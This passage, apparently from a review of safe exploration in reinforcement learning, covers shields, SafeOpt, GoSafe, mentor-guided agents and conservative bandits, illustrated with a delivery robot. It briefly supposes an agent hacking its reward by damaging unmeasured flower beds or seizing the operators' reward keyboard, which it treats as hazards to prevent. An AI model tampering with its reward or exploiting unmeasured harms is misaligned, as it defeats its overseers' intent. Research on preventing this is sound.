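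The gains were smaller in richer environments. McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC and WCSAC on versions of the goal and button tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 10. The two methods' rewards differed by about one point or less, which is within the spread between runs. On the button task, when the limit applied to the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC met it with a cost of 9.6, while WCSAC missed it with 11.9. When the limit applied to the worst quarter, both methods exceeded it, and ORAC's cost was higher, at 12.7 against 11.4. Meeting the limit also depended on tuning, as only one of the five combinations of optimism settings they report for the button task did so.

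CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy supply, gives a better idea of what an agent loses by being cautious. The agent must keep the building comfortable and reduce its demand on the grid, and it benefits during rare power cuts if it has stored energy in the battery. The limit of 720 applied to the worst 5 per cent of months.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Cost in the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
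| Limit on expected cost | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Optimistic exploration recovered about a seventh of the reward lost to the worst-case limit, while worst-case cost rose only slightly. During power cuts, the share of time when the temperature was outside the comfort band fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Over-caution doesn't account for all of the remaining gap in reward, because the first method broke even its own limit and preparing for power cuts itself lowers reward. ORAC also doesn't guarantee safety during training, because it tries paths that might have low costs and sometimes finds that their costs are high.

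### When blocking does no harm to learning

Some systems block unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. A *shield* is a program that checks the available actions at each step and removes those that would break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the effect as learning in a new environment in which the unsafe actions don't exist. The agent can still find the best safe policy if that policy never uses a blocked action.

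Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a shield can keep an agent safe without ruling out near-optimal safe policies, even when every action carries some risk. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must stay below a chosen level, say 10 per cent. The shield first computes the lowest achievable risk from every state, then lets the agent divide the 10 per cent among the states it may reach next. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum risk of 2 per cent or to one with a minimum of 10 per cent. The average is 6 per cent, so the shield permits the action, and the agent can use the remaining 4 percentage points to take risks that bring more reward. Every policy that follows these rules is safe during and after training, and the best of them comes as close to the best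 safe policy as the accuracy of the risk calculation allows.

The guarantee requires the designers to know in advance how actions lead to danger, though not what rewards they bring. A shield built on a wrong model can be over-cautious in ways that the agent cannot correct. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a shield can remove the best safe actions. A shield can instead learn its model during training, but the agent then has to gather data on actions that the shield does not currently allow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this creates trade-offs between safety and exploration. Methods that certify their own safe set as they learn have the same difficulty.

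Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, sets a more demanding standard: a restricted agent should still be able to learn the true value of every action, as an unrestricted one would. Chen proves that this is possible exactly when the agent can still try every action in every state by at least one permitted route. Suppose a robot starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid and, because of a faulty motor, must not move right twice in a row. It can still move right from the second square of the top row if it gets there by going down, right and up, and the rule likewise leaves it a way to try every other move. But if the robot may move right only straight after moving down, it can never move right in the top row, because no downward move ends there.

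Chen's condition fails for any action that a rule always forbids in some state, such as stepping into the water from a particular square. This often doesn't matter, since an agent can find the best policy without learning the exact value of drowning. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives every permitted action some chance of being chosen, which a greedy agent does not do. Building such a supervisor doesn't require a model of the environment, but checking the condition in advance requires a fully known, deterministic environment.

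### Harmful habits behind a limit

There is much better evidence on over-caution than on agents that keep harmful habits. In Mani and McCarthy's experiments, the cost signal covered every harm that counted, so an agent could not persist in an unmeasured one. The delivery robot, by contrast, can damage flower beds without penalty. A practised trip along the towpath earns 8 points and a trip through the garden earns 7, but the robot might bump into a railing on each of its first few towpath trips. With a penalty of 3 points per collision, those trips would earn only 5, so the robot would stay in the garden. None of these experiments tests whether limiting one harm can keep an agent doing another in this way.

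*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest evidence. The researchers trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake, where a player can win by eating all its apples or by cutting off the opponent. Their shield looked several moves ahead and blocked risky turns. Some versions also deducted 100 points for every blocked action, so that the agent could still learn from them. The researchers trained a deliberately reckless agent under each arrangement, then had each one play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

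| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with deductions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with deductions | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the agent that learned by crashing, but they won fewer games than it did once the shield was removed. A shielded agent loses no points for a dangerous turn that the shield blocks, so the turn can look as good as a safe one and remain in the policy. Deducting points for these turns helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a deduction for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later is harder to learn from than the crash itself.

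In this case, an estimation error causes the lock-in. The score already penalised losing, and an agent that kept training without the shield could presumably unlearn the dangerous turns by crashing. Könighofer and colleagues instead recommend keeping the shield on after training. That works as long as the shield does, since none of the agents lost a game to a collision with a strict shield in place.

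## Can an agent find the best safe behaviour if it may only try what it knows to be safe?

The delivery robot's safe set can't grow under the ten-trip rule, but a safe set can grow if the agent may judge an untried option by its results on similar ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built a well-known algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. One application was choosing electrical stimulation to treat spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can cause pain. In SafeOpt, the score itself must never fall below a set level. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, adapted SafeOpt to robots by measuring safety separately from the score, since a controller can perform well on average and still overshoot dangerously.

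### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

Suppose an engineer tunes a drone's controller with a single dial. Each test flight gives a performance score and a safety margin. The margin is the drone's smallest distance from a wall minus the clearance it must keep, in metres, and it must not fall below zero. SafeOpt needs one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, say 5, and a limit on how fast the margin can change, say 0.5 metres per step of the dial. It then repeats four steps.

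1. It estimates the margin and the score at every setting, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to give similar results. The model gives a range that very probably contains the true value. After a flight at 5, the range for the margin there might be 1.5 to 2.5 metres.
2. It enlarges the safe set. The margin at 5 is at least 1.5 metres and shrinks by at most 0.5 per step, so every setting from 2 to 8 is safe.
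3. It lists the certified settings worth testing. Some might have the best score, because the top of their range is at least as high as the bottom of every other certified setting's range. Others might expand the safe set. Setting 5 is one of these, because a margin of 2.5 metres there would certify everything from 0 to 10.
4. It tests whichever listed setting has the widest range, and starts again.

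In symbols, SafeOpt certifies a new setting *b* if some setting *a* in the safe set satisfies

*l*(*a*) − *L* × |*a* − *b*| ≥ 0,

where *l*(*a*) is the bottom of the range for the margin at *a* and *L* is the limit on how fast the margin can change.

Step 4 protects the search from the hot stove effect, because a setting at the edge of the safe set can be worth testing even if its score is poor. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always tested the certified setting with the highest plausible score, using 100 random problems with 100 safe starting points each. The variant did worse on average because it sometimes neglected low-scoring settings at the edge and got stuck. An unrestricted search found better settings than any safe search could have reached, but it tested unsafe ones on the way.

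### The best setting within reach

The *reachable set* starts with the known safe settings. It adds every setting the agent could certify by measuring their margins to within a small error ε, then every setting it could certify by measuring those, and so on until nothing new qualifies. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the engineer chooses in advance, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one in the reachable set. The proof requires a finite list of settings, a correct limit on the rate of change, and a margin and score that vary smoothly enough for the model.

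The best reachable setting is not always the best safe setting. This limit applies to any algorithm with the same measurements and assumptions as SafeOpt, because none could certify a setting outside the reachable set as safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) drop the assumed rate of change and rely on the statistical model alone, but they also aim only for the best reachable setting, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) has the same goal.

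Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, give an example where the difference is large. They used SafeOpt to control combustors of the kind found in gas turbines, where sound and flame can reinforce each other until the pulsations damage the machine. To show a weakness of the method, they made up a problem with one control setting between 0 and 16. The aim is to make the score as low as possible while a second quantity, the constraint value, stays under a limit. Two separate regions are safe, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. Their formulas give these values:

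| Setting | Score (lower is better) | Constraint value (limit about 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, near the starting points | 322 | 1.9 |
| 7.5, the best in the first region | 101 | 2.0 |
| 10.5, in the gap | 580 | 5.3 |
| 14, the best safe setting | −155 | 2.4 |

SafeOpt started near 2, safely reached the best setting in the first region, and never tried 14. Although 14 is almost as far below the limit as 7.5, the search could certify it only by going through the unsafe settings in the gap, so more rounds would not have helped. Dharmaputra and colleagues point out that one starting point near 14 would have been enough.

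An overcautious assumption can stop the search even where there is no gap. If the drone's engineer assumes that the margin may change by 2.5 metres per step, even an exact reading of 2 metres at setting 5 does not certify setting 6 as safe, and the drone stays at 5 permanently. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a poor starting set combined with conservative exploration can have this effect. Assuming too little change is dangerous, because a safe set built on invalid ranges can include unsafe settings, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates.

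### Crossing the gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt treats each test as a single event, in which the agent picks a setting and then finds out whether it was safe. A robot usually takes some time to fail, though, and another controller may be able to take over before it does. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this time to search outside the first safe region. Their algorithm has three stages:

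1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting position until it can neither expand the safe set nor improve the best setting.
2. It starts experiments from other positions and speeds, still using only combinations that it has certified. This shows from which states (positions and speeds together) each known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones, and watches the robot's state. If the state reaches the edge of the area where a backup works, a controller that is safe from there takes over. If the experiment finishes without a takeover, the setting joins the safe set and stage 1 resumes around it.

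Stage 2 comes before stage 3 because a robot that knows how to recover from only a few states would have to interrupt almost every doubtful experiment. An interrupted setting may still be safe, so GoSafe keeps a list of interrupted experiments. Unlike a learner caught by the hot stove effect, once it has learned to recover from more states, it can repeat the experiments it would no longer need to stop.

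GoSafe needs at least one safe controller at the start, smooth behaviour across both settings and states, and continuous monitoring of the robot. Under these assumptions, it has the same high-probability safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It also finds the best safe setting overall, to within a small error, if the robot's path under that setting never touches the edge of the largest area in which it can learn to recover. If the best controller briefly takes the robot through a state with no known backup, GoSafe interrupts it every time and never learns how well it performs.

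Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two settings of the controller that has to balance the pole upright. After 20 experiments, SafeOpt had found the best controller in the first region. GoSafe used another 100 to learn where it could recover, then searched the whole range. The backup ended most of these later experiments early, but the search eventually found a second safe region. The pole never fell in several runs of the whole procedure. A rival method that permits failures found a similarly good controller after 28 experiments in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first and 7 in the second.

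The best controller in the second region was only slightly better than the best in the first, so this robot had lost little performance by being stuck in the first region. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can cross a gap without an accident, but it doesn't show how much robots usually gain by doing so. The researchers also took practical shortcuts, such as fixing the width of the confidence ranges, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *GoSafeOpt* to robots whose state takes many numbers to describe, and tested it on a robot arm.

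Engineers can also give the agent a trusted backup policy in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this and proves that its agent approaches the best safe policy overall, provided that the backup's expected cost from every state is no higher than the best safe policy's.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

A drone's engineer can turn the dial from 5 straight to 8, but a rover has to drive through every place on the way. It may reach a spot that is safe to stand on but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines an agent as safe if, when recalled at a random moment, it can get home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

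The agent also needs to know which way back to take. Suppose it could step onto a square with one exit, which is on the left in half of the maps it considers possible and at the top in the other half. Every map has a way home, but if trying the wrong exit is fatal, the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works often enough across all the maps the agent considers possible. Finding every policy that meets this requirement is intractable in general, so they use a stricter test that is easier to calculate but may reject some safe moves.

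In their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An unrestricted explorer goes wherever it expects to uncover the most new squares, while a restricted explorer must also have a way back. In one grid, the unrestricted explorer dropped into a place it could not climb out of and never saw the rest of the map. In a second grid, the restricted explorer at first refused a move because it could see no return path, then judged the move safe after seeing more of the map from elsewhere. The unrestricted explorer was lucky with its second move and got stuck on its third. Across randomly generated grids, requiring a way back increased the share of squares that the agent explored.

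Requiring certainty can still keep an agent from exploring. In a third grid, moving east offered many new squares, and only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the return. The agent would not move east when the required probability of return was 100 per cent. It did when the required probability was lower, even though the stricter test had doubled its estimate of the risk.

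Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
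| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover explored much more when the safety requirement was looser, but it did worst with no requirement at all, and soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring 100 per cent certainty of a way back made safe exploration impossible, because the rover could never be completely sure of one. These results come from one patch of ground, and a 70 per cent requirement allows a 30 per cent chance of losing the rover, which few space agencies would accept. When the researchers based the calculation on a single average map instead of the range of possible maps, the rover did as badly as with no requirement, even at 98 per cent.

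### Expanding the safe set faster

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, combine SafeOpt's certification method with the requirement of a way back. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, certifies a place only if it is safe and the agent can both reach it from places already in the safe set and return. The agent knows where each move leads but has to learn which places are safe and which give reward. It first travels to the places it is least certain about on the frontier of its safe set. Once its uncertainty is low enough, it concentrates on collecting reward.

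Murali and colleagues' main advance is speed. They replace the Gaussian process, whose update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time stays the same however many there are. However, the agent needs more measurements, and part of its uncertainty never disappears. With the settings in their tests, the range around each estimate always extends more than 0.08 in either direction.

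They prove that the agent ends up with a near-optimal policy, but only compared with the best policy "restricted to the safe space". This comparison leaves out any high-reward area that the agent can reach only by crossing unsafe ground, even if the area itself is safe. The agent's policy may fall short of the best one by up to 2*w*/(1 − γ), where *w* is the half-width at which the agent stops exploring and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. In their tests γ is 0.99 and *w* has to be more than 0.08, so the allowed shortfall is more than 16. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the guarantee is fairly loose even within the safe space.

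On real Martian terrain data, with slopes above 29 degrees off limits, the agent finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. Murali and colleagues report that it certified nearly three times as many places as safe, earned a mean reward of 0.98 instead of 0.57, and had no safety violations, while the earlier method had one. The ratio of certified places may be unreliable, because their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells of the grid they describe. The earlier method also stopped exploring once the best-looking plan led back into the safe set, which is probably part of why it certified fewer places. Such a rule saves time, but it can make an agent settle before it has learned what lies just outside the safe set.

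### What the starting point decides

Unless an agent can recover from a trial that may be unsafe, its starting point determines what it can ever find. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often get a safe but poor starting point from a simulation or from their knowledge of the machine. Poor performance at the start matters much less than being in the wrong region. In the two-region example, a search that started at 12.5, the worst setting in the second region, would have begun with a score of about 101, the same as the best setting in the first region, where the other search ended.

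If the operator replaced the ten-trip rule with SafeOpt and started from the first week's routes, the delivery robot could add streets similar to those routes. It might never certify the towpath as safe, because the towpath runs beside water and is unlike any of its known routes. A robot that could stop and back out from any point on the towpath could try it on the first day.

However, neither SafeOpt nor GoSafe would keep the robot out of the garden if safety still meant only avoiding collisions. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating safety costs from reward prevents reward hacking, but it does so only for harms that the cost measures.

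## Can an agent keep learning without risking disaster?

SafeOpt, GoSafe and similar methods start from something the agent already knows, such as one safe setting or a working backup controller. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have no such knowledge. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. It may miss Heaven if it leaves an action untried, but trying one may trap it in Hell.

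Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and worked out what happens to an agent that is certain to behave optimally eventually.

### Why trying everything ends badly

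Their theorem covers every *computable* environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Such an environment may change over time, and it need never restart. Let *B*(*h*) be the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve after a history *h* of actions and observations, and let *V*(*h*) be the expected future reward of the agent's own policy. Both give less weight to later rewards, and both run from 0 to 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

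*B*(*h*) − *V*(*h*) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. For weak asymptotic optimality, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.

Both quantities are measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. This standard is lenient, but it is still dangerous.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or a strongly asymptotically optimal agent loses access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, there is no recognisable, recurring situation in which the agent could bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

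If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no means of destroying itself.

The proof shows that the agent can never permanently stop trying an action. Suppose the delivery robot travels along the canal every morning and could swerve towards the water. It has swerved 20 times, gained nothing, and now stops for good. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st swerve, then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot can't tell the two apart because it never makes that swerve. In the other environment, swerving is worth 1 every morning, and the robot's behaviour always falls short of that by a fixed margin. The robot is therefore not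 asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument applies to any number of swerves and to any other course of action available in a recurring situation, so the agent must try each one infinitely often. If every swerve has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting the robot in the canal, its chance of staying dry is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 swerves and below 0.005 per cent after 10,000. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

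The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it applies only to agents that start out treating every computable environment as possible. If the designer can rule out a hidden reward behind the 21st swerve, the agent has no reason to make it. People routinely rule out such possibilities without testing them. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

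A Bayesian agent may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that the second action never gives a reward and a 25 per cent probability that it does so from the beginning. Trying it at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 still gives nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent should then give up, so it would never discover a reward that starts at step 1,000. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying. An agent on its own, in a world that might contain anything, seems to need to accept some risk of lock-in to survive.

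### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves its experiments to a mentor, either a person or an existing program. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It starts with a probability for each possible environment and each possible mentor policy, and updates these probabilities as it learns. The more information it expects to gain from following the mentor for the next few steps, the more likely it is to hand over control.

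Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the chance that Mentee hands over control tends to zero, and its expected future reward is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the real environment and the mentor's real policy among the possibilities, and that rewards beyond some horizon count for very little. The chance of handing over control tends to zero because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If that chance kept exceeding some fixed value, Mentee would have to gain infinite information.

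The phrase "from the same position" leaves the same loophole as before, because a mentor who took over after Mentee was trapped would do no better. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Mentee can still generalise badly and enter a trap by taking the action that looks best.

In a simulation, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave −30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor while handing control to it on about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, so the more useful result is that Mentee learned from the mentor without copying its random movement.

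Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added protection for the steps the agent takes by itself. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs. It asks the mentor when that policy, in that model, would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or when every option has a worst case of zero.

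This agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, plus one about safety. Let *E* be any event that has not yet happened, and let *p* be the initial probability the agent gives to a "doom model", which matches the real world until *E* happens and then pays zero reward for ever. In this notation, Cohen and Hutter's result is that

probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/*p*.

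With at least this probability, either the mentor causes *E* first or *E* never happens. Until *E* happens, the doom model predicts as well as the true model, so no evidence can favour the true model over it. While the agent keeps the doom model in its set, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This works for any *E* that a program can recognise within the computing limits that define the agent's set of models, even if the designers never described or thought of it.

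The required pessimism can be extreme. If *p* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β above 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives no guarantee unless *p* is above 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions beforehand would help, since it would raise the probability of the true model and, with it, that of the doom model. They acknowledge that the agent is practical to compute only with very simple sets of models.

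### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

An agent can decide when to ask for help by measuring how similar its situation is to earlier ones, without calculating probabilities for whole worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. The agent never sees the payoffs and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

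The key assumption, *local generalisation*, is that if the agent applies the mentor's advice for one situation to another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two. With this assumption alone, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting damage. As the agent's planned lifetime grows, its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

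The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in a world without resets, where the agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to train the learning algorithm.

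Over *T* steps, the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward each grow no faster than about *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. The shortfall compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the difference counts at every later step, so this guarantee doesn't have the loophole that Mentee's does.

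Both rates per step do approach zero, but very slowly when situations have many features. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives these figures for a million steps:

| Features describing a situation | Power of *T* | Questions per 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53 |

The figures are upper limits, so the trend matters more than the exact numbers. The agent learns only by asking, and its questions have to cover the whole range of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded data would considerably reduce the number of questions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

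### What happens to the mentor's flaws

All these guarantees set the mentor's performance as a minimum, and an agent may exceed it. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. Their agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, which it can do because the mentor tries both. As β approaches 1, however, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take falls to zero, provided that a program within the same computing limits can identify such actions.

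Suppose the delivery robot's mentor is a courier who never uses the towpath. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will almost certainly never use it either, however much it would earn there. A courier who took the towpath one morning in a hundred could show the robot that the route is worth 8 points. Plaut and colleagues describe a supporting 2019 result by Kosoy, which shows that in a world with finitely many states, an agent can eventually earn the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A mediocre mentor with varied habits may therefore be more useful than a better one who always does the same thing.

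Harmful habits pass to the agent more easily. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers only events that have never happened, so it no longer applies to garden crossings once the courier has driven through the communal garden. Crossing the garden earns 7 points and taking the road earns 4, so the robot has good reason to cross the garden routinely. Cohen and Hutter say explicitly that the theorem prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it.

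The agent in the 2025 paper ignores observed reward and learns only from the mentor's choices. If the mentor is a courier who keeps to the road, the agent would learn to keep to the road too, even though crossing the garden scores more. A faulty score therefore can't lead it to take a shortcut, but the agent also can't use a good score to learn to outperform the courier.

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose operators type the reward on a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether its reward is whatever someone types or reflects how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that kept both possibilities in its set would judge the plan by the less favourable one, in which it would get little reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and say it needs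 more rigour.

A mentor who acts can protect the agent from dangers that a supervisor with a veto would miss. Both Cohen papers note that people may not recognise that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous, but would be very unlikely to carry it out themselves.

### Paying for trials out of savings

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood, when parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. For losses that an agent can make up later, it can explore without a mentor if it limits the total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the usual choice and α the share the company can afford to lose. After *t* rounds,

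budget = total reward so far − (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀,

and the budget must never fall below zero. Each round with the usual choice adds αμ₀ on average, and these savings pay for experiments.

Suppose the delivery robot usually chooses the garden, which earns 7 points a trip, and α is 10 per cent. The robot must then average at least 6.3 points a trip, and each garden trip earns 0.7 more than that. If no trip can earn less than 0, nine garden trips earn enough extra points for the robot to try the towpath once, however badly that trip goes.

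| Trips | Points from these trips | Total so far | Minimum allowed | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 through the garden | 63 | 63 | 56.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 on the towpath, gate locked | 2 | 65 | 63 | 2 |
| 7 through the garden | 49 | 114 | 107.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 on the towpath, gate open | 8 | 122 | 113.4 | 8.6 |

The robot can now take the towpath again immediately, and every trip with the gate open adds 1.7 to the budget. If each trip had to earn at least 6.3 points, the robot could never try the towpath, because it might find the gate locked. With a budget, it can keep trying the towpath after the kind of bad luck that made it stop in its first week.

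The value of α sets how many usual trips the robot must make before a trial that might earn nothing. The number is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 when α is 10 per cent and 99 when it is 1 per cent. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of limit where the available choices change from round to round, and also finds that a small α makes the agent overly conservative.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest plausible average in each round. It then estimates the budget cautiously, using the low end of each option's plausible range, and tries the option only if the budget would stay at zero or above. Otherwise it makes the usual choice. With a probability that the designer sets in advance, the limit holds in every round, and the regret over *n* rounds with *K* alternatives is at most of the order of

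√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀),

where *L* grows logarithmically with *n*. The first term is what the algorithm would lose without a budget, so the price of caution is the second term, which soon becomes small by comparison. A simpler method, which saves up enough for all its future experiments before starting any, multiplies the main term by 1/(αμ₀) instead. With α at 0.1 and μ₀ at 0.5, that is a factor of 20. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added loss of about *K*/(αμ₀) in the worst case. In their simulations with α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the version with no budget.

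The guarantee applies to the options' average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. Wu and colleagues point out that enforcing the limit in every round usually gives worse results in practice than enforcing it only at the end, because the agent can't explore early. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests a compromise that checks the budget only at set points and lets it go negative in between.

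A budget is harder to manage when actions have delayed effects. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), returning to the usual policy may not add to the budget straight away, and no learning agent can guarantee that its actual total reward will never fall below that of the usual policy. Reward built up earlier also can't make up for a failure that ends all future reward, such as losing the robot in the canal after nine good trips.

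The budget also has no effect on an error in the reward. It counts only observed reward, so sixteen of the eighteen trips in the example crossed the flower beds.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues set the budget in terms of harm and add a backup, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes the action and the backup then takes over. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup takes over instead. With a budget of 5 and harm so far of 1, the agent may take the action if the estimate is 3, but not if it is 4.5. As the agent learns more about its surroundings, the estimates fall and it needs the backup less often.

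SOOPER also discourages the agent from settling for the backup's behaviour. It trains the agent's policy in a learned simulation where an episode ends as soon as the backup would step in. The agent's reward at that point is a low estimate of the total reward the backup would have collected from there, so the agent benefits from learning any safe route that yields more. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, which serves the same purpose as SafeOpt's tests at the edge of the safe set.

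Under assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves and how accurate the model's uncertainty estimates are, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove an upper limit on the total reward the agent loses while learning the best safe policy.

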